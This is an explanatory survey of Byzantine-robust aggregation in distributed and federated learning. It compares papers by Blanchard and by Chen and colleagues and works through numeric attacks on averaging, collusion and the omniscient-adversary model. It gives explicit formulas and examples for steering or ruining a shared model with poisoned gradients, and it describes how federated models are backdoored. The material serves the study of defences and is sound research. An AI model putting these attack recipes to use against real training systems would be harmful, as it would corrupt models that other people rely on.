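Blanchard and colleagues worked on distributed computing at EPFL in Lausanne. They posted their preprint in March 2017. Later that year they presented a short version, *Brief Announcement* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), at the distributed computing conference PODC, and the full version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), at the machine learning conference NIPS.

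Lili Su also co-wrote the second paper, with Yudong Chen of Cornell and Jiaming Xu of Purdue. Its first version is dated 17 May 2017, and they presented it at the SIGMETRICS conference in June 2018. They had learned of the Lausanne preprint while preparing their own.

Both papers use a trusted server and synchronous rounds, and both allow the Byzantine workers to know everything and collude. Both also point out that one such worker is enough to defeat averaging. They differ in the kind of training they have in mind:

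| | Blanchard and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Distributed stochastic gradient descent | Federated learning |
| Each worker's data | A new independent sample every round | A fixed private share of the N examples |
| Loss | May be non-convex | Expected risk is strongly convex |
| Byzantine workers | 2f + 2 < n | 2f + 1 ≤ n |
| Result | Training reaches a region where the gradient is small | Training approaches the best parameters exponentially fast, up to a statistical error |

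Blanchard and colleagues were concerned with industrial training, where thousands of processors may work on one model. The March preprint lists stalled processes and biased data samples as practical causes of Byzantine behaviour, and the NIPS version adds software bugs and attackers. Their aggregation rule, Krum, selects the vector closest to its nearest neighbours. Their theory allows non-convex losses, so it covers neural networks in principle, but it gives no rate of convergence. It also requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small relative to the true gradient.

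Chen and colleagues are concerned with federated learning, in which training runs on phones and other devices that belong to other people and that an attacker can reprogram. In a company's own data centre, they argue, the system's architecture, hardware and monitoring provide security. Each device also has little data and a slow connection. Training a finished model on each device would need too much local data, and updating a shared model with one example at a time would need too many rounds of communication. They therefore choose gradient descent in which every device, or worker, uses all its data in every round. The server divides the workers into groups, averages the gradients in each group, and takes the geometric median of the averages.

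Using the same data in every round complicates the proof. The noise in each round would be independent of the current parameters if the samples were new, but when samples are reused, the parameters depend on that noise through earlier rounds, and also on whatever the Byzantine workers sent. A bound on the error at one fixed set of parameters is then not enough, so Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all possible parameters at once.

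Without faults, the final model's distance from the best parameters is of the order of √(d/N). With f Byzantine workers, it is at most of the order of √(d(2f + 1)/N). Leaving constants aside, twelve Byzantine workers make the bound five times as large as in the fault-free case. The number of training rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of N.

At PODC, Blanchard and colleagues called Krum the first provably Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rule for distributed stochastic gradient descent, and they made a similar claim at NIPS. The exact wording matters because related results already existed. Feng and colleagues had proved that learning could tolerate arbitrary results from some machines, but in their method the machines communicated only once, at the end. Su and Vaidya had proved results for gradient-based methods with Byzantine machines, but only for one variable. Blanchard and colleagues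 acknowledged related work by Su and Vaidya as an important step, but noted that it was restricted to one dimension. They also mentioned a version for several dimensions that works only with a finite set of possible states.

Chen and colleagues emphasise accuracy, low communication and the ability to learn when each worker has few examples. They do not list being first among their contributions. They distinguish their goal, finding the parameters with the lowest expected risk on new data, from that of Blanchard and colleagues, which they read as minimising the average loss on a given dataset. The proof for Krum needs only unbiased gradients of some function Q, which can be either the average loss or the expected risk, depending on where the samples come from.

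### What changed in the move to learning

A trusted server prevents equivocation, so the methods in the 2017 papers need only an honest majority, or slightly more, instead of the two thirds that Su and Vaidya's method needs.

Without a server, the original Byzantine problem of reaching agreement returns. In the decentralised training that Cambus and colleagues study, each worker keeps its own copy of the model and sends its gradient to all the others. A Byzantine worker can prevent the others from collecting the same set of gradients, and their models may then diverge. Exact agreement would take f + 1 rounds of messages for each training step. Cambus and colleagues instead use approximate agreement, with a number of rounds that grows logarithmically with the step number.

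Melnyk describes a way to limit equivocation in such a network when n > 3f. Every machine reports the vectors it has received, and a machine accepts a vector only if at least n − f machines report the same one. With four machines and f = 1, three reports must match. Two honest machines can then never accept different vectors from the same sender, though one may accept a vector while the other accepts none.

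Another change is that honest inputs rarely match. Working copies of a flight program give the same output, so a machine with a different output must be faulty. But honest workers that use different samples almost always send different vectors. In the earlier example of a training round, two workers sent (1.0, 2.0), two sent (0.9, 2.1), and worker 2 sent (1.2, 1.8). No vector has a majority, and worker 2 could decide the vote by copying either pair. With millions of parameters, usually no two vectors would match.

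Byzantine agreement offers little protection here, because it determines the outcome only when all the honest machines start with the same value. When honest workers start with different gradients, a procedure could meet the definition even if every machine adopted a Byzantine worker's vector. The server needs a rule that uses the distances between vectors, assuming that honest ones lie near the true gradient.

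A Byzantine-resilient aggregation rule can give only an approximate answer, but stochastic gradients are approximate anyway, and later rounds can correct small errors. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require only that the rule's output should, on average, point roughly in the direction of the true gradient and that its size should stay bounded. A Byzantine vector whose error is no larger than ordinary sampling noise may still be mistaken for an honest one. Early in training, when the gradient is large, such an error does little harm. Near a critical point, the gradient can be smaller than the noise, and Byzantine workers can then bias the direction of the step.

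## How can one worker make the average come out as any vector?

An average is a sum divided by a fixed number, so whoever chooses the last term of the sum can choose the result. If four numbers add up to 4, a fifth number of −9 brings the sum to −5 and the average to −1. A Byzantine worker can do the same with gradients, one parameter at a time. In the first lemma of their March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that adds up the workers' vectors with fixed weights.

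### The lemma and its proof

A linear aggregation rule multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

F(V_1, …, V_n) = λ_1 V_1 + … + λ_n V_n

The weights λ_i are all nonzero, and averaging is the case where each is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector with d entries. The lemma states that worker n can make the output equal U, whatever the other workers send.

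For the proof, let worker n send

V_n = U/λ_n − (λ_1/λ_n) V_1 − … − (λ_{n−1}/λ_n) V_{n−1}

The server multiplies this vector by λ_n and gets U − λ_1 V_1 − … − λ_{n−1} V_{n−1}. It then adds the honest workers' terms, λ_1 V_1 + … + λ_{n−1} V_{n−1}, which cancel the subtracted terms and leave U.

Under averaging, the formula becomes

V_n = nU − S

where S is the sum of the other n − 1 vectors. The term −S wipes out the honest workers' contribution. The term nU puts the target in its place, multiplied by n because the server will divide by n.

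The proof holds for any loss, any data and any number of parameters. The attacker needs only about n × d additions, the same as the server needs to compute the average.

Because worker n can pick a new U in every round, it controls training throughout. If it always picks U = 0, the model never moves. If it picks U = −g, where g is the true gradient, every step goes uphill. Specialists did not find this surprising. A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues called the result straightforward, given the paper's definition of Byzantine resilience. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) calls the standard method "easily seen to be vulnerable to even a single Byzantine failure". The lemma mattered because most distributed training at the time used averaging.

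### The attack on the five-worker round

In the earlier honest round, the model starts at (0, 0), the step size γ is 0.1, and the average of the five gradients is (1, 2). If worker 5 is Byzantine, the other four still send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.9, 2.1) and (0.9, 2.1), so S = (4, 8).

Suppose worker 5 wants the average to be (−1, −2), the exact opposite of the honest result. It sends 5 × (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18). The server computes the sum (4, 8) + (−9, −18) = (−5, −10) and divides by 5 to get (−1, −2). The model then moves to (0.1, 0.2) instead of (−0.1, −0.2).

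Worker 5 can also aim at a particular set of parameters. To take the model from (0, 0) to (3, 3) in one step, the average must be (−30, −30), because the server multiplies it by 0.1 and subtracts the result. Worker 5 therefore sends (−150, −150) − (4, 8) = (−154, −158).

| Worker 5's aim | Average needed | Vector sent | Model after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the protocol | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
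| Stop the model | (0, 0) | (−4, −8) | (0, 0) |
| Reverse the step | (−1, −2) | (−9, −18) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Jump to (3, 3) | (−30, −30) | (−154, −158) | (3, 3) |

Adding honest workers makes the honest average more accurate but does not prevent the attack. If the honest gradients still average (1, 2), a single attacker among 1,000 workers can reverse the step by sending (−1,999, −3,998). The length of the required vector grows in proportion to n, but the attacker can send a long vector as easily as a short one.

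### Steering the model over many rounds

For any target parameters y, the same calculation gives the vector that takes the model from x_t to y in one round:

V_n = n(x_t − y)/γ − S

The first term is large when the target is far away or the step size is small. In the jump to (3, 3), the attacker's vector is about 221 long, while an honest gradient is about 2.2 long. The attacker can send much shorter vectors by spreading the move over more rounds. To cover the same distance in 100 equal steps, worker 5 needs an average of (−0.3, −0.3) in each round. In the first round it sends (−1.5, −1.5) − (4, 8) = (−5.5, −9.5), which is about 11 long, mostly because it has to cancel the honest gradients. In later rounds S changes as the model moves, and the attacker adjusts its vector to match.

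Once the model is at the target, x_t − y is zero and the attacker only has to send −S, the negative sum of the honest gradients at that point. If those gradients still averaged (1, 2), this would be (−4, −8). *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses the same fact in a proof, showing that if the model settles at the attacker's target under a constant step size, the attacker's vector must settle at the negative sum of the honest gradients.

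This holding vector is n − 1 times as long as the average honest gradient, so it is modest with five workers and long with thousands. Its length also depends on where the attacker wants to hold the model. A neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, including local minima that are poor models. If the attacker moves the model to one of these minima, the honest gradients there average close to zero and pull the model back after small disturbances, so training stays there even if the attacker then follows the protocol.

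### How little the attacker needs to know

The exact formula uses S, the sum of the vectors the other workers send in the same round. The 2017 papers assume that Byzantine workers know S. Averaging still fails without this assumption, because an attacker can replace S with a guess.

Let m be the true mean of the other n − 1 gradients and m′ the attacker's guess. The attacker sends nU − (n − 1)m′, and the server's average is

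U + ((n − 1)/n)(m − m′)

The output misses the target by slightly less than the error in the guess. In the example, m is (1, 2). If worker 5 guesses that m is (1.1, 1.9) and wants the average to be (−1, −2), it sends (−5, −10) − (4.4, 7.6) = (−9.4, −17.6). The average is then (−1.08, −1.92), so the model still moves almost straight uphill.

The error from a wrong guess does not depend on U, so it matters less when the target is distant. An attacker that knows nothing about the other gradients can guess that their sum is zero and send nU. For the jump to (3, 3), worker 5 would then send (−150, −150), and the model would move to (2.92, 2.84).

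The attacker can make a better guess of m without seeing the other workers' gradients. As a worker, it can draw a sample and compute an honest gradient of its own. If its data come from the same distribution as everyone else's, that gradient is an unbiased estimate of m. Because both the estimate and m are noisy, the average misses the attacker's target by an expected squared distance of σ²(n − 1)/n, where σ² is the variance of one honest gradient. With the earlier estimate of 0.03 for σ², the typical miss is about 0.15. The attacker thus controls the update about as precisely as one honest worker can estimate the gradient. In this round it would hit the target exactly, because worker 5's honest gradient, (1.0, 2.0), equals the mean of the other four.

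The server's broadcasts are another source of information. The difference between two successive models, divided by the step size, is the average of the previous round. The attacker multiplies it by n, subtracts the vector that it sent itself, and is left with the previous round's S. Farhadkhani and colleagues build their "counter-gradient attack" on this. In each round the attacker assumes that the others will send what they sent last time, starting from a guess of zero. It needs only the step sizes, the last two models and its target. (Their server adds up the gradients instead of averaging them, so the attacker does not even need to know n.)

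The one-parameter model from the start shows how the model settles under attack. The honest slope at x is 4x − 12, and honest training would end at x = 3. Suppose that four honest workers compute this slope exactly, the fifth worker wants x = 1, the step size is 0.01, and training starts at x = 0. The attacker's first guess at the sum of the honest slopes is wrong, and the model goes to 1.096. The attacker then works out that the sum was −48 and uses it as the guess for the second round, which takes the model to 0.965. The next two values are 1.004 and 0.999. Each miss is proportional to the change in the honest slopes since the previous round, so the guesses improve as the model moves less each round.

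Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the attack converges to its target in a form of personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model and a penalty keeps it close to the shared one. The proof requires a convex, smooth loss, a small constant step size and a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the two models. They also tried the attack on images of handwritten digits, with one attacker against ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. The attacker succeeded in imposing its target model, which labels each digit as the next one up and 9 as 0.

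*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) applies the same algebra to federated averaging, where clients send models instead of gradients. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault such as classifying green cars as birds, in a model that otherwise works normally. It trains a model with the backdoor, subtracts the current shared model, and multiplies the difference by a number that offsets the server's averaging. The paper assumes that the other clients' differences from the shared model roughly cancel out when training is close to convergence, which amounts to guessing that S is zero. An attacker that doesn't know the right multiplier can raise it each round and test how well the backdoor works. If the multiplier is too small, the attacker's model only partly replaces the shared one, but the backdoor still works fairly well.

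An attacker that only wants to ruin the model needs to know even less. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) consider fake clients that have no training data and don't know the server's learning rate or aggregation rule. They see only the models the server broadcasts. Each fake client picks a useless model, such as one with random parameters, and in every round sends the direction from the current model to the useless one, multiplied by a million. With 1,000 genuine clients and plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on all three datasets tested. Sending random noise multiplied by a million had the same effect.

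An attacker needs a reasonable guess to control the average precisely, but only a large enough vector to destroy the model. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Cao and Gong used for handwritten digits, ten such clients among 1,010 push the model past the useless one, to about 98 times the original distance on the other side, and the next round pushes it back even further.

Cao and Gong chose a fixed target because the effects of random noise can cancel from one round to the next. This matters when the server weakens each attack by filtering or shortening vectors, but an attacker doesn't need to persist across rounds against plain averaging. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) develops the idea into an attack that pushes in a consistent direction across rounds and adjusts its strength, again without information about genuine clients or the server's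 defence.

### Unequal weights and running averages

Giving some workers less weight than others does not prevent the attack, because the lemma already covers unequal weights. Suppose worker 1 has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1. To make the output (−1, −2), worker 5 now sends (−19, −38). The honest terms add up to (0.9, 1.8), and adding worker 5's term of (−1.9, −3.8) gives the target. Compared with equal weights, the attacker's vector is about twice as long, and the honest workers' gradients are less well averaged. If worker 1 is the Byzantine one, its extra weight makes the attack easier. The same reasoning applies to federated averaging, where clients with more data have more weight.

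A linear rule can exclude a worker only by giving it a weight of zero. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could do this to the Byzantine worker, but would first have to find out which worker that is. The server could well reject a vector such as (−9, −18) because it looks suspicious beside four vectors near (1, 2), but the weights would then depend on the vectors received, and the rule would no longer be linear.

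Averaging over time does not stop the attack either. Many training methods use momentum, in which the server mixes each new average with its earlier updates. If the new average counts for a tenth of the update, worker 5 needs an average ten times as large. In the first round, with nothing carried over, it would send (−54, −108) to get an update of (−1, −2). In later rounds it also subtracts the carried-over part, which it can work out from the models the server has broadcast. With a smaller step size, the attacker likewise needs a longer vector to move the model by the same amount.

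### Averaging a random subset

The server could also average only a few randomly chosen vectors, so that a Byzantine worker often has no influence. Chen and colleagues reject this idea because the adversary in their model knows the outcomes of the server's random choices, as well as the other workers' gradients. It therefore knows which vectors the server will average.

Suppose the server averages only three of the five vectors, and in this round it picks workers 1, 2 and 5. The two honest vectors add up to (2.2, 3.8). Worker 5 sends 3 × (−1, −2) − (2.2, 3.8) = (−5.2, −9.8), and the average is (−1, −2). Worker 5's vector is shorter than the one it needs for the full average, because it has fewer honest gradients to cancel. Worker 5 can send its honest gradient in rounds when the server does not pick it, to avoid suspicion.

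Keeping the random bits secret would not protect the method. Worker 5 knows that any group it joins will include two other workers, and it can guess that their gradients add up to (2, 4). It then sends (−5, −10) in every round. When the group is workers 1, 2 and 5, the average is about (−0.93, −2.07). Worker 5 loses a little precision, and it has no effect in the 40 per cent of rounds when the server leaves it out. But one successful round is enough to move the model anywhere, and the chance that the server leaves worker 5 out ten times in a row is about 1 in 10,000.

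In federated learning, the server picks a much smaller share of the clients, so a single attacker may wait a long time to be picked. If the server picks 1,000 of a million clients per round, a given client has a 63 per cent chance of taking part at least once in 1,000 rounds. Honest clients may have time to repair the model after an early attack, but Cao and Gong point out that an attacker picked near the end of training can do substantial damage. They argue that this rare case is enough to show that averaging is not secure.

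Random selection can weaken even rules that are much more robust than averaging. These rules need most of the vectors they combine to come from honest workers. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) notes that a random group can have a Byzantine majority even if most workers are honest, and that this is more likely to happen at least once as the number of rounds grows. With 15 honest and five Byzantine workers, a random group of four has at least three Byzantine members about 3 per cent of the time. Over 100 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 96 per cent.

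*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests an attack that exploits these rounds, also with 15 honest and five Byzantine workers. Whenever the Byzantine workers are in the majority, each sends the difference between the starting parameters and the current ones, to push the model back to where it began. None of the robust rules tested withstood this attack unless the method also clipped the vectors (limited their length).

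### The breakdown point of the mean

Statisticians knew the average had this weakness long before anyone used it in distributed training. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. David Donoho and Peter Huber introduced the version for a finite number of inputs in 1983. For the mean of n workers' gradients, it is 1/n, because altering a single gradient can push the average past any limit.

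Feng and colleagues' figure of zero for the mean is consistent with this, because 1/n approaches zero as n grows. Some statisticians use a slightly different definition. A set of MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), defines the breakdown point as the largest share of bad inputs for which an estimate stays bounded. For the mean that share is exactly zero, since one bad input is still enough to move it without limit.

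The lemma is a stronger result than the mean's breakdown point of zero. A low breakdown point means that a few bad inputs can push the estimate very far, but not necessarily to a value the attacker chooses. According to the lecture notes, the largest value in a sample also has a breakdown point of zero. The first entries of the four honest gradients are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. If the server used the largest entry, worker 5 could raise the result from 1.2 to a million but could never bring it below 1.2. With the mean, worker 5 can produce any number, separately for every parameter.

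### What the lemma leaves open

The lemma assumes the attacker can send vectors of any length, but a server can limit that length. In norm clipping, the server picks a limit M and shortens every longer vector to length M without changing its direction. Suppose M is 3. The four honest gradients are between 2.1 and 2.3 long, so they stay as they are. The attacker's vector (−9, −18) is about 20 long and shrinks to (−1.34, −2.68). The average is then (0.53, 1.06), which has the same direction as the honest average and about half its length, so the attacker has slowed training but not reversed it.

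Clipping before averaging is a non-linear rule. If worker 5 doubles its vector to (−18, −36), its clipped vector stays the same and so does the average, whereas the output of a linear rule would change. A related method, centred clipping, starts from an estimate of the average and limits how far each vector can be from it. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes how the method becomes plain averaging when the limit is infinite, and ignores the workers and returns its starting estimate when the limit is zero. The lemma applies only when the limit is infinite. Choosing a limit between these extremes is difficult because the value the theory requires depends on the variance of the honest gradients, which the server cannot compute without knowing which workers are honest.

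The experiment with handwritten digits gives some evidence that the attack's success depends on the length of the vectors. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance, the server could reject any vector above a fixed length as implausible. The counter-gradient attack had succeeded under the squared penalty but failed after this change.

A limit on length is an incomplete defence because several attackers can each send a shorter vector. To stop 100 workers from training a model, a single attacker must send a vector 99 times as long as the average honest gradient. Ten attackers need vectors nine times as long, and 40 need vectors only one and a half times as long, which may be hard to tell from noise in honest gradients. Cao and Gong combined clipping with a rule that drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.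 With one fake client for every ten genuine ones, the best accuracy they could reach on images of clothing was 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without an attack. A lower limit weakened the attack further but also shortened honest updates, which made the model worse.

The breakdown point can't be used to judge whether a clipped average is safe. Davies and Gather show that an estimate confined to a fixed range has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, because no amount of bad data can push it to infinity. A clipped average can never be longer than M, so it also has a breakdown point of 1. But enough Byzantine workers can still turn it so that the update moves in a direction that increases the loss.

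The lemma doesn't cover non-linear rules, and some of them also fail. The preprint by Blanchard and colleagues describes one that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and two colluding workers can defeat it.

The lemma shows that one worker can set the average to any vector, but most faulty workers do not do this. If worker 5 crashes and the server uses a zero vector in its place, the average is (0.8, 1.6), and the model's step is in the right direction but 20 per cent too short. If a bug reverses the sign of worker 5's gradient, the average is (0.6, 1.2), and the step is 40 per cent too short. Training still works in both cases. But if an error turns the first entry of worker 5's gradient from 1 into a million, the first parameter moves by about 20,000 in a single step. An accident is very unlikely to produce the exact vector in the proof, but a large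 enough error can damage the model just as badly.

Another NIPS reviewer of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues voted against it for a similar reason, arguing that real failure rates are low enough for averaging to remain very competitive. The reviewer did not dispute the lemma. In the paper's experiments, Krum was far less accurate than averaging when no worker was Byzantine, and showed an advantage only when a third of the workers were. The reviewer could not think of an application in which so many machines would fail.

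## What is the adversary assumed to know and do, and why assume so much?

An attacker can ruin averaging while knowing almost nothing about the other workers. Researchers looking for a better aggregation rule still assume an adversary that knows everything and directs all the Byzantine workers, because a proof that the rule works has to cover the worst vectors anyone could send.

### What the adversary can do

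In their March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues describe the adversary in one sentence. The Byzantine workers have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the other workers' vectors, and can collaborate. Chen and colleagues give a longer list:

| Power | Blanchard and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Know the aggregation rule | Yes | Yes, with the rest of the server's program |
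| Know the honest workers' vectors | Yes | Yes |
| Know the data and the workers' programs | Implied by "full knowledge" | Yes, including all N examples |
| Know the server's random choices | The rule makes none | Yes |
| Choose vectors jointly | Yes | Yes |
| Control different machines in different rounds | Not mentioned | Yes |

The last row matters less than it seems to, because Blanchard and colleagues' condition for a good rule applies to each round separately and must hold whichever f workers are Byzantine. Their argument therefore still works if those workers change from round to round.

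An adversary that switches machines between rounds is harder to catch. With five workers and f = 1, it could control worker 5 in the first round, worker 2 in the second, and so on. After five rounds every worker would have sent one false vector, and the server would learn nothing from a record of suspicious senders. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) mentions this risk and describes omniscience as the ability to spy on any server or honest worker, which lets Byzantine workers send vectors with about the same size and spread as honest ones.

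### What the adversary cannot do

The adversary can read everything but can change only f vectors per round. It can't alter the server's program or the honest workers' messages. A Byzantine worker also can't pose as several workers, because the server counts one vector from each.

Whether a worker counts as honest or Byzantine depends on what reaches the server. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) considers an attacker that controls only the connection between a worker and the server. That worker counts towards f even if the machine itself works correctly.

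Chen and colleagues add that the adversary cannot change the data stored on the workers, though Byzantine workers can lie about their data. This restriction matters because the adversary can move between machines, and a worker it releases goes back to sending correct gradients. If the adversary could also corrupt the data, a released worker would keep sending wrong gradients, and with f = 1 all five workers could have bad data after five rounds. Chen and colleagues say their method still works if data is corrupted on at most f different machines during the whole run.

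The limit f is the hardest part of the model to justify. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows f and suggest estimating it from past failures, but past failures are of little use in predicting what a deliberate attacker will do. An intruder who can read every machine in the system could presumably take over more than a few of them. The combination of unlimited knowledge and limited control is therefore an odd description of a real attacker, and it makes more sense as a way to set up a proof.

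Blanchard and colleagues' model also assumes, without saying so, that the adversary cannot know the samples before the workers draw them. The workers draw new samples in every round, and the honest gradients must be unbiased at the current parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and the loss on each example is ½(x − a)², where a is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The true gradient is x. An adversary that knew every worker would draw a = 1 in the next round could first steer the model to x = 1. The honest gradients would then all be zero, although the true gradient there is 1, so they would no longer be unbiased.

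### How the mathematics grants these powers

Blanchard and colleagues model the vectors that n honest workers would send as independent random vectors V_1, …, V_n, identically distributed with the true gradient g as their mean. The adversary replaces any f of these with vectors B_1, …, B_f, which may be any random vectors, "possibly dependent on the V_i's". An aggregation rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if its output points roughly along g on average and has a controlled size, for every choice of the B's and of the f workers.

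The definition allows the B's to depend on the V's, so the adversary can know the honest vectors. If the B's had to be independent of the V's, the definition would cover a worker that sends random noise but not one that reacts to the others, as in the attack on averaging, where the Byzantine vector is nU minus the sum of the honest vectors. The B's may also depend on one another, so Byzantine workers can collude.

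The condition must hold for every possible choice of the B's, including the one a perfectly informed attacker with unlimited computing power would make. The definition therefore doesn't need to mention the adversary's computing power or knowledge of the rule.

Some later definitions leave out probability altogether. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, use one called (f, κ)-Byzantine robustness. Take any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them, and let m_S be the mean of the group. The rule's output F must satisfy

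‖F − m_S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖V_i − m_S‖² over the group S)

The server doesn't know which workers are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of that size, and one of these groups contains only honest workers. The constant κ limits how far the output can be from the group's mean, relative to the group's spread.

In the earlier round with five workers, the four honest vectors have mean (1, 2) and an average squared distance of 0.03 from it. If a rule meets the definition with κ = 1, its output must lie within √0.03, or about 0.17, of (1, 2), whatever worker 5 sends. As Touat and colleagues note, such a bound holds regardless of what the attacker knows or which strategy it uses, so the guarantee for a single round is the same whether or not the attacker is omniscient.

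### What collusion adds

Two attackers can sometimes defeat a rule that a single attacker cannot. Blanchard and colleagues show this with a rule in which the server adds up the squared distances from each submitted vector to all the others, then selects the vector with the smallest total. The rule seems to protect against outliers because a vector far from the rest has a large total.

Suppose that d = 1 and five honest workers send −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. One attacker sends 70. The server selects 0.1, which is an honest value. Now a second attacker joins and sends 11.67, the mean of the six numbers already submitted (70/6). The totals change as follows:

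| Value sent | Total with one attacker | Total with two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4,914 | 5,053 |
| −0.05 | 4,907 | 5,044 |
| 0 | 4,900 | 5,036 |
| 0.05 | 4,893 | 5,028 |
| 0.1 | **4,886** | 5,020 |
| 11.67 (second attacker) | – | **4,083** |
| 70 (first attacker) | 24,500 | 27,903 |

The server now selects 11.67, more than a hundred times as large as any honest value.

The reason is an identity for squared distances. For any submitted vector U, the total squared distance to the n vectors equals

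n‖U − m‖² + (total squared distance of the n vectors from their mean m)

The second term is the same for every candidate, so the server always selects the vector nearest the mean. With one attacker at 70, the mean is 11.67. The attacker's value is 58.33 from the mean and the honest values are less than 12 from it, so the server selects an honest value. A second attacker sends the mean, which leaves the mean unchanged, and the server selects that vector because its distance is zero.

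The first attacker uses the attack on averaging to place the mean of the first six values anywhere. Its partner then submits that mean, which the server selects. The first attacker's own vector has no chance of being selected and serves only to move the mean. A lone attacker cannot both move the mean and be selected, because moving the mean further puts its own vector further from the mean.

The attackers need only a rough idea of the honest workers' values. With the decoy at 70, the server selects the second attacker's value if it is anywhere between 0.1 and about 27.8. But the two attackers must coordinate. If both sent 70, the mean would be 20, and the server would again select 0.1.

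The weakness comes from counting distances to remote vectors, which lets a decoy influence the choice between the others. Blanchard and colleagues therefore designed Krum to count only each vector's distances to its nearest neighbours.

### Why assume the strongest adversary?

The main argument for the strong model, which was also the argument behind SIFT, is that a single proof covers every weaker fault, including those nobody has thought of. The NIPS version of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues lists even slow networks as a cause of failure. Chen and colleagues say they use Byzantine failures to capture how unpredictable a very large system of dissimilar machines can be.

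Machines can act as if they were colluding even when nobody is attacking. If the same faulty software runs on twenty machines, all twenty may send the same wrong vector in the same round. This would be nearly impossible if faults were independent, but the Byzantine model allows it.

The strong model also avoids relying on secrecy. Training software is often public, and participants in an open training run have to know the protocol. A guarantee that held only while the attacker did not know the aggregation rule would no longer hold once the rule leaked.

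The assumption is still common. *ProDiGy* (2025) calls it the strongest adversarial model and assumes that Byzantine clients can collude and have full knowledge of the server's rule and the honest updates. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves convergence against omniscient attackers in a network without a server. Its guarantee depends on a high-probability bound on how many attackers a machine selects when it samples others to learn from. An adversary that could also control the random selection would defeat this bound, so "omniscient" doesn't mean the same thing in every paper.

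### The price in the proofs

An unrestricted adversary makes it impossible to write down how one round affects the next, because the current parameters depend on the adversary's strategy in earlier rounds, and nobody can specify that strategy in advance.

When workers draw new samples in every round, as Blanchard and colleagues assume, this does little harm. The new honest gradients are independent of one another and unbiased at the current parameters, no matter how the model reached them, so the condition for a single round applies again.

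Chen and colleagues assume that the data stay fixed and that the adversary knows all of them. The adversary can then look for parameters at which those examples happen to be misleading, and steer the model towards those parameters. Chen and colleagues' bound covers this case because it holds for all possible parameters.

The proof relies on a property of the groups of workers whose average gradients go into the geometric median. A group is sound if its average gradient, computed honestly, would stay within a certain error of the true gradient at every possible parameter vector x. The permitted error grows with x's distance from the best parameters. Whether a group is sound depends only on its data, which the adversary cannot change.

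Suppose there are ten groups, nine of which would have accurate averages if every worker were honest, and f = 3. Three Byzantine workers can spoil at most three groups in a round, which leaves at least six accurate averages out of ten. By a lemma about the geometric median, the server's result then differs from the true gradient by at most six times the error permitted in an accurate average. This holds in every round, even if the adversary moves to different groups, so the argument doesn't depend on the history of the attack.

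Using more groups lets the server tolerate more Byzantine workers but reduces accuracy, because each group has less data and its average is noisier. Chen and colleagues say this trade-off may come from their method of proof and may not be fundamental.

### Is omniscience realistic?

One objection is that no real worker knows this much. A phone in a federated system has the current model and its own data, but not the other phones' gradients. The survey *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) concludes that attacks with full knowledge seem impractical and serve only as an upper bound on the harm. It also reports that attacks become far less effective as the attacker's knowledge decreases.

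Baruch and colleagues showed in 2019 that harmful attacks on robust rules do not require omniscience. Their attacker sees only the data of the workers it controls. If the honest workers draw from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate the mean and spread of everyone's vectors from a representative group of corrupted workers. It then makes changes small enough to pass for ordinary noise. With 20 per cent of the workers corrupted, the attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50 per cent, despite the defences then in use.

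This result weakens the claim that omniscience is unrealistic, because an attacker can estimate much of what an omniscient one would know. Designers who assumed a less informed adversary might therefore gain little. The result also shows that assuming omniscience guarantees little by itself, since a less informed attacker did serious damage to defences that were claimed to resist omniscient ones.

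The theorems behind the defences may still be correct. Krum's guarantee, for example, requires the noise in the honest gradients to be small compared with the true gradient. When the noise is larger, harmful vectors can look honest, and the guarantee no longer applies. Xie and colleagues point out that even if a rule's output is proven to stay within some distance of the true gradient, it can still point the wrong way near the end of training, when the gradient is very small. In both cases the problem is in the theorem's assumptions about honest workers or its guarantee about the output, so assuming a more knowledgeable adversary would not fix it.

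### Does protection against the strong adversary cost more?

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, address the objection that arbitrary behaviour by an omniscient worker is largely fictitious. They compare the Byzantine model with data poisoning, in which a corrupted worker follows the protocol but uses falsified data. If protecting against Byzantine workers led to much worse models, it would be better to design for data poisoning, the weaker threat.

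For the losses they study, it doesn't. With f poisoned workers, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than the order of

(f/n) × ζ²/μ

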